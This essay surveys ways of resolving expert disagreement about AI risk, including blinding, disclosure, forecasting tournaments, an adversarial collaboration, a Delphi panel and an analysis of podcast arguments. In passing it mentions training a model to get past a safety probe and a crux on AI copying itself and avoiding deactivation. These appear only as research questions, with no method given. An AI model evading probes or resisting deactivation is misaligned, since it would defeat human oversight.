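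It is hard to measure how many results blind analysis has changed, because a team that works blind doesn't also produce the answer it would have reached otherwise. Medical trials allow a direct comparison for a related practice, blinded assessment of patients. In 2012, Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected 21 trials in which some assessors knew which treatment each patient had received and others did not. On average, the assessors who knew exaggerated the treatment's benefit, measured as an odds ratio, by 36%.

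Blinding works when people can make their choices without seeing the answer, as they often can when measuring a physical constant or reading a patient's X-ray. Someone writing an essay about whether AI will escape human control is nearly impossible to blind, because the writer knows the conclusion from the start.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure of interests, the easiest and most common safeguard, is meant to let readers discount biased advice. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in an experiment published in 2005.

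Volunteers guessed how much money was in jars of coins they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jars up close sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. Among the volunteers whose advisers had this conflict of interest, one group learned about it and another did not.

| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average guess |
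|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16 | $14 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Disclosure led the advisers to exaggerate more. They may have expected the volunteers to discount their advice and compensated for it, or felt that a fair warning entitled them to exaggerate. The volunteers did discount the advice, but not enough. When they knew about the conflict of interest, they earned less money and their advisers earned more.

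The experiment used a game with coins and a one-off adviser, whereas a scientist who exaggerates risks a reputation built over years, and other experts can check the claims. Disclosure also lets outsiders study bias across a whole field, as Barnes and Bero did with reviews of passive smoking. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to treat disclosure as a cure. An employee who mentions owning AI company stock gives readers a reason for caution but doesn't tell them how large a correction to make.

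### Which disputes about safety agendas could use these methods

Each safeguard depends on a condition that some disputes about AI safety meet and others don't.

| Safeguard | What it requires | How well safety disputes fit |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial collaboration | A result that both sides accept in advance as a test | Well for claims about current models, badly for claims about far more capable ones |
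| Registered reports and trial registration | A main outcome chosen before the results exist | Well for planned experiments, though a new model may appear before reviewers finish |
| Blind analysis | Decisions that people can make without knowing the answer | Well for grading a model's outputs, badly for risk estimates based on argument |
| Disclosure | Readers who know how much to discount | Badly, since nobody has measured how much equity affects a researcher's judgement |

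The first condition is the most important, and a calculation with the engineer and the theorist shows why. Suppose the engineer gives an 80% chance that probes will keep working on much more capable models, and the theorist gives 20%. They train a current model to get past a probe. Both agree that the probe has a 90% chance of surviving if probes will work in the long run, and 30% if they won't. If the probe survives, the engineer should move to about 92% and the theorist to about 43%. If it fails, they should move to about 36% and 3%, so either result brings them closer together.

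Now suppose the theorist thinks that current models are too weak to evade a probe, and that this probe therefore has a 90% chance of surviving whether or not probes will work in the long run. If it survives, the theorist should stay at 20%. The experiment is just as rigorous as before, but the theorist has no reason to accept it as a test.

Many disputes between experimenters and theorists are like this. John Wentworth, for instance, thinks much of the field works on easy problems that leave the hard ones untouched, so a success on an easy problem would not impress him. The organisers of an adversarial collaboration on AI risk faced the same difficulty and had to look for questions whose answers would be known within a few years. Some disagreements are not about predictions. Ethics researchers, for example, ask whose objectives an AI system should serve, which no experiment can answer.

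A narrower dispute can still be worth settling. The engineer and the theorist could agree on how large a model must be, or how much training it must have, for a surviving probe to count as evidence. If the theorist can't name any such model, the engineer at least learns that more experiments of this kind won't change the theorist's mind.

Researchers could also copy the way Bowes and colleagues chose their measure. People who disagree about whether models are becoming more deceptive could list every existing test of deception, rate each one independently, and discard any that one of them considers flawed. Before running the remaining tests, they would need to agree on how large a change would matter, a step Bowes and colleagues left out.

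## Structured attempts to settle disagreement about AI risk

The engineer and the theorist could test their probe within months, but nobody can run an experiment on whether AI will destroy humanity by 2100. People who want to settle that dispute have to work with forecasts, arguments and nearer-term events that might change someone's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute has made two of the most thorough attempts.

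### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the chances of various catastrophes. Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, describes four stages. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them with people from their own group, joined mixed teams, and then looked at another team's forecasts. The organisers rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accurate predictions.

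Experts and superforecasters disagreed about AI more than about any other danger. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. After four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

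Both groups underestimated near-term AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an entry in an online reference work, mentions a September 2025 follow-up that found both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7% to benchmark results that did occur.

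This record is a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' timelines, but a weaker reason to distrust their extinction forecasts, because someone can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

Some readers thought the tournament had been too shallow to change anyone's mind. The writer Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before and had to discuss them alongside a dozen other questions. One participant complained that they hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. The institute designed its next project partly to test these objections.

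### Two camps, eight weeks

In April and May 2023, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration between 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it. The 2024 report gives the full details, and *Risk Analysis* published a version as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

The sceptics came from the tournament, where each had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned camp consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The organisers expected all of them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, suggested the first candidates.

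Participants debated on a private forum and had a video call with someone from the other camp every two weeks. On the calls, they had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

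All participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant that humanity went extinct, or that its population or economy stayed below a tiny fraction of today's for at least a million years.

| Camp | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
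| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned participants' median estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times at the end. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited something like an argument, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived.

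The sceptical and concerned camps generally understood each other's arguments. In a final survey, both listed the best arguments for each side, and each camp's account of the other's case largely matched what the other had written. The sceptics' main omission from the concerned case was the claim that survival would need many things to go right. Some participants still felt misunderstood, and people can list an argument without appreciating its strength. But unfamiliarity, Field's suggested explanation for scepticism among AI experts, can't explain why people who had studied the arguments for 80 hours barely changed their views.

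### What a crux is worth

The participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes, almost all of which would have an answer by 2030. The organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high they would put the long-run risk if it happened. The organisers then calculated how high each person should put the risk if it didn't happen, because someone's current estimate of the risk must equal the average of their two possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each is.

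Each question received two scores. Its value of information is how much one person's estimate is expected to change when they learn the answer. Its value of discrimination is how much the answer is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people. Both scores use logarithms, because a change from 0.1% to 0.2% can matter more than one from 15% to 18%.

The best crux for bringing the camps together was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. The organisers illustrate it with two participants, a sceptic given the alias Blake and a participant concerned about AI risk given the alias Yael.

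| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current risk estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that the evaluator finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk estimate if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk estimate if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The organisers needed one probability for the pair to weight the two outcomes, so they converted 15% and 31.5% into odds, took the geometric mean (the square root of the product), and converted the result back to a probability of about 22%. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than the current gap. On the organisers' logarithmic measure, the crux removes 5.35% of the disagreement.

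Even that reduction depends on the compromise over how likely the finding is. With Yael's figure of 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because nobody who reasons consistently can expect new evidence to push their own estimate in a particular direction. With Blake's 15%, it falls to about 20.9, because dangerous abilities would appear less often than Yael expects. That would not mean the two had found a test that would bring them to a shared answer, since they would end up further apart if the abilities did appear.

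Other sceptics would react more strongly than Blake. The table gives the median risk estimate in each camp for five of the questions.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if not | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation | 25% | 23% | 1% | 0.1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 6% | 32% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
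| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 28% | 17% | 1% | 0.02% |
| A panel chosen by the concerned camp accepts a theoretical solution to alignment | 2% | 24% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 25% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The median sceptic gave only a 1% chance that an evaluator would find these abilities, but would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold if one did. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of it rising to 1%, because the estimate should then already be above 0.1%.

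Among the questions that would be answered by 2030, both camps found it most informative whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics cared about superforecasters and ignored alignment researchers, while the concerned camp cared most about alignment researchers. The organisers think participants mainly treated a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign that important evidence had appeared. That is reasonable, but it means the two camps could learn the same news from different authorities in 2030.

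Several commonly debated questions about AI's abilities and economic effects had little or no value for either camp. Participants also disagreed about what very fast growth would mean. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, ten of the 22 would raise their risk estimates, eight would lower them and four would leave them unchanged. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show how powerful AI had become.

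### Different time horizons and different burdens of proof

The camps largely agreed that powerful AI was coming, but disagreed about what would follow and when. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work (the median probability was 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned camp).

At one participant's suggestion, the organisers asked about a broader set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a collapse in human well-being.

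| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The concerned camp put the total risk over a thousand years at about 40%, and the sceptics put it at about 30%. The concerned camp expected the danger this century, while the sceptics spread it over many centuries. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

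The similar totals show less agreement than they seem to. A forecast for the year 3023 is close to guesswork, and the list of outcomes is broad enough that two people could both say 35% while imagining different disasters. But the different dates explain how a person can consider AI very dangerous and still give a tiny risk for 2100. Several sceptics said even their own low figures were worryingly high.

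The rest of the disagreement was about what needs proving. Sceptics observed that the world usually changes slowly, and reasoned that many separate things would have to go wrong for everyone to die. Concerned participants looked at what has happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived, and reasoned that people would survive only if many things went right. One of them, under the alias Teshi, called these styles of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure".

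Two people could agree on the probability of every step and still reach very different estimates of AI risk, depending on whether they assume survival or extinction by default. Suppose five independent events each have a 50% chance of going well. The risk of extinction is about 3% if extinction requires all five to go badly, but about 97% if survival requires all five to go well.

The concerned camp also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, one reader suggested that they relied on such arguments out of necessity rather than preference. Nobody has ever built an AI that could wipe out humanity, so a sceptic can point to history, whereas anyone who expects a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another reader accepted this but thought it didn't help the concerned camp, because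 long arguments about the future are usually wrong, however good the reason for making them. That reader saw the arguments' failure to persuade people with excellent forecasting records as a strong warning sign. However, those records come mostly from questions that resolve within two years, and the same kind of forecasters had just underestimated AI progress.

### How far to trust the result

With 11 people in each camp, the project could easily have missed a modest effect. If the discussions had a one in ten chance of persuading each sceptic, there would still be a 31% chance that none of the 11 changed their mind. The project also had no comparison group, and AI was constantly in the news during the two months, so nobody knows how the estimates would have moved without the discussions.

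The organisers deliberately chose people who disagreed strongly, which is sensible for studying a dispute but makes persuasion less likely. They included few researchers with intermediate views, who might have been easier to persuade. Almost all the sceptics were professional-standard forecasters without a career in AI safety, whereas the concerned participants were recruited through a funder and a movement that already took the risk seriously. Any difference between the camps could therefore come from their occupation, their community or how the organisers found them.

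The sceptics also had extra reading and meetings with specialists who could make the case for concern, while the report describes no equivalent preparation in sceptical arguments for the concerned participants. The project was therefore a better test of whether sceptics would change their minds than of whether concerned participants would.

The conditional forecasts, on which all the crux scores depend, were unstable. One question was about two incidents in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. The concerned participants' median estimate of the risk if this happened was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour on a version of the same question. The 17% was lower than their estimate of the risk if the incidents didn't happen. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also said that new policies would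 hardly affect their estimates, but some later lowered their estimates because of growing interest in policy.

The wording of questions also caused trouble, because two people who agree on a crux can still disagree about whether it has happened. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong pointed out that, for the most advanced models, one of a question's resolution criteria was much harder to meet than the others, because those models need specialised hardware.

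Most importantly, this collaboration has not yet produced the evidence that was meant to settle the disagreement. The pairs who studied goal setting or income had data to analyse together, but these participants had only predictions about what they would think later. Their failure to converge is also not especially unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that only about 34% of participants in such projects clearly reported that anyone had updated their beliefs.

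### Anonymous ratings and joint statements

Participants in a Delphi study are anonymous, which is meant to reduce the influence of status and group loyalty. They give ratings and reasons, read what the others wrote, and may then revise their answers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds with 272 experts in late 2025. The experts rated 24 kinds of risk, from false information to weapons, for the following five years.

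The panel estimated that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations carried on as usual. It put the chance at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9 to 26.4) for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapon design, and at 16.6% for races between developers or states. With practical safeguards in place, it still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

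These numbers look far more alarming than the tournament's, but "catastrophe" here could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to something like democracy, whereas in the tournament it meant the deaths of about 800 million people. The Delphi figures are also averages, which a minority of high estimates can raise. If eight experts say 5% and two say 80%, the average is 20%, although most of them said 5%.

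The separate ratings are also hard to combine. If all 24 risks were independent, and 18 had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years while the other six had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be 89%. The risks clearly aren't independent, since an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. The figures are more useful for ranking risks than for deciding how worried to be.

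Anonymity can stop a junior researcher from deferring to a famous one, but it can't correct for who chose to join the panel. Agreement would also be hard to interpret, because people who see the group's answers may move towards them just to agree, without having found a better reason.

Opponents can also publish what they agree on. In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and other writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years, issued a joint statement with Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who predict in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread slowly, as earlier technologies did. They agreed that AI far more capable than today's would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread soon, so part of their dispute is about timing. A joint statement can correct a caricature, but it doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind, and both sides can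 leave out points they dispute.

Kokotajlo also took part in an "anti-debate" on regulation with the policy writer Dean Ball. After first arguing for their own views, each had to make the best case for the other's view and attack their own (Boeree, in *Anti Debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI Policy*). The sceptical and concerned participants in 2023 had already shown that people can describe an opposing argument well without accepting it.

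### What podcast guests disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse what guests said about AI on 491 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. The models broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises, including premises the speaker seemed to take for granted. They sorted the premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions, and value judgements.

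The models then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. In 82% of them, one person could not consistently hold both conclusions. For these pairs, the models looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else.

Some types of premise are more common than others, so Koçak and colleagues compared each type's share of the root disagreements with its share of all premises.

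| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgements | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, so more agreement about values would not bring them closer. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks good AI systems can protect people from bad ones. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and thinks humanity would get no second chance after a failure.

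For AI companions, by contrast, value judgements made up 33.4% of disagreements and 25.6% of premises, and people also disagreed about what counts as a genuine relationship. The sample was small and neither excess was statistically significant, but the comparison suggests that the method can detect disagreements about values when they exist.

Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 arguments the models extracted, but that check did not cover how well the models judged where two speakers disagreed. The speakers were also all guests of a single host, and the models had inferred 42.5% of the value judgements. Koçak and colleagues cite the 2023 collaboration as independent support for the finding that values matter little. This support is weak because that project asked for the probability of a catastrophe, a question designed to have an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's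 values. Values might well matter more in a debate about whether to pause AI development.

### Temperament, training or argument

In the podcast analysis, the speakers disagree about how AI works and what it will do, which seems to favour explaining their views by their arguments. But Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why people hold their premises. Someone whose anxious temperament led them to think AI is dangerous would normally argue that a misaligned system will seek power, rather than cite their anxiety, and that argument would appear in the models as a claim about cause and effect.

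The crux forecasts are better evidence that argument shapes participants' views. The median sceptic named a finding that would make them ten times as worried, and the median concerned participant named several that would cut their estimate of the risk by more than half. If they would react as they predicted, evidence matters to both groups. It is harder to explain by argument alone why they disagree about which evidence to expect and whom to trust to interpret it.

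Training plausibly explains part of that. Superforecasters earn their reputation on questions that typically stay open for months, where assuming that little will change usually works well. Safety researchers spend much of their time on systems that don't exist yet and so have no track record. Each camp relied on the kind of reasoning its work rewards. But selection would produce the same pattern, since people who distrust long arguments may be more likely to become good forecasters and less likely to join a field founded on them.

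The evidence for temperament is weaker. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that sceptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered more emails, and suggested that the sceptics might be more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned camp was more open to experience. Nobody tested either idea by giving the participants a personality questionnaire. Superforecasters who had already finished a four-month tournament were also bound to be diligent, whatever they thought about AI.

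One of the institute's readers suggested testing whether concerned people trust long theoretical arguments on every subject or only about AI. If they trust them on every subject, they have a general style of reasoning, which could come from temperament or training, but if they trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for a conclusion they are attached to. The institute could repeat the collaboration with the same people on an unrelated dispute and give them the questionnaires that Sulik and colleagues used on psychologists.

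### From risk estimates to safety agendas

The tournament, the collaboration, the Delphi study and the podcast analysis all concern how dangerous AI is or which dangers matter most. None had participants choose between interpretability, evaluations, theory and the other safety agendas.

Two of the 2023 cruxes concern technical progress on AI safety. The median concerned participant thought there was a 5% chance of an accepted theoretical solution to alignment by 2030, and would lower their risk estimate to 2% if one were found. They gave a 10% chance to a capable language model that provably never describes violence, whatever the user tries, and would lower their estimate to 8% if one were built. One participant said that such a model would require very advanced interpretability. Neither achievement would change the median sceptic's estimate.

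These forecasts can't show which agenda deserves more money. Participants spent only about ten minutes on each, and a world in which researchers have solved alignment probably differs from ours in other ways that also make it safer. The forecasts also leave out how much the chance of success would rise with extra funding.

A funder could ask researchers directly how much a breakthrough would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose an interpretability researcher and a theorist both think that $100 million would raise the chance of some interpretability breakthrough by 20 percentage points. The interpretability researcher thinks the breakthrough would cut the risk by 5 points, and the theorist thinks it would cut it by half a point. The grant would then cut the risk by 1 point by the first estimate and 0.1 points by the second, even though both agree on how much it would improve the chance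 of a breakthrough.
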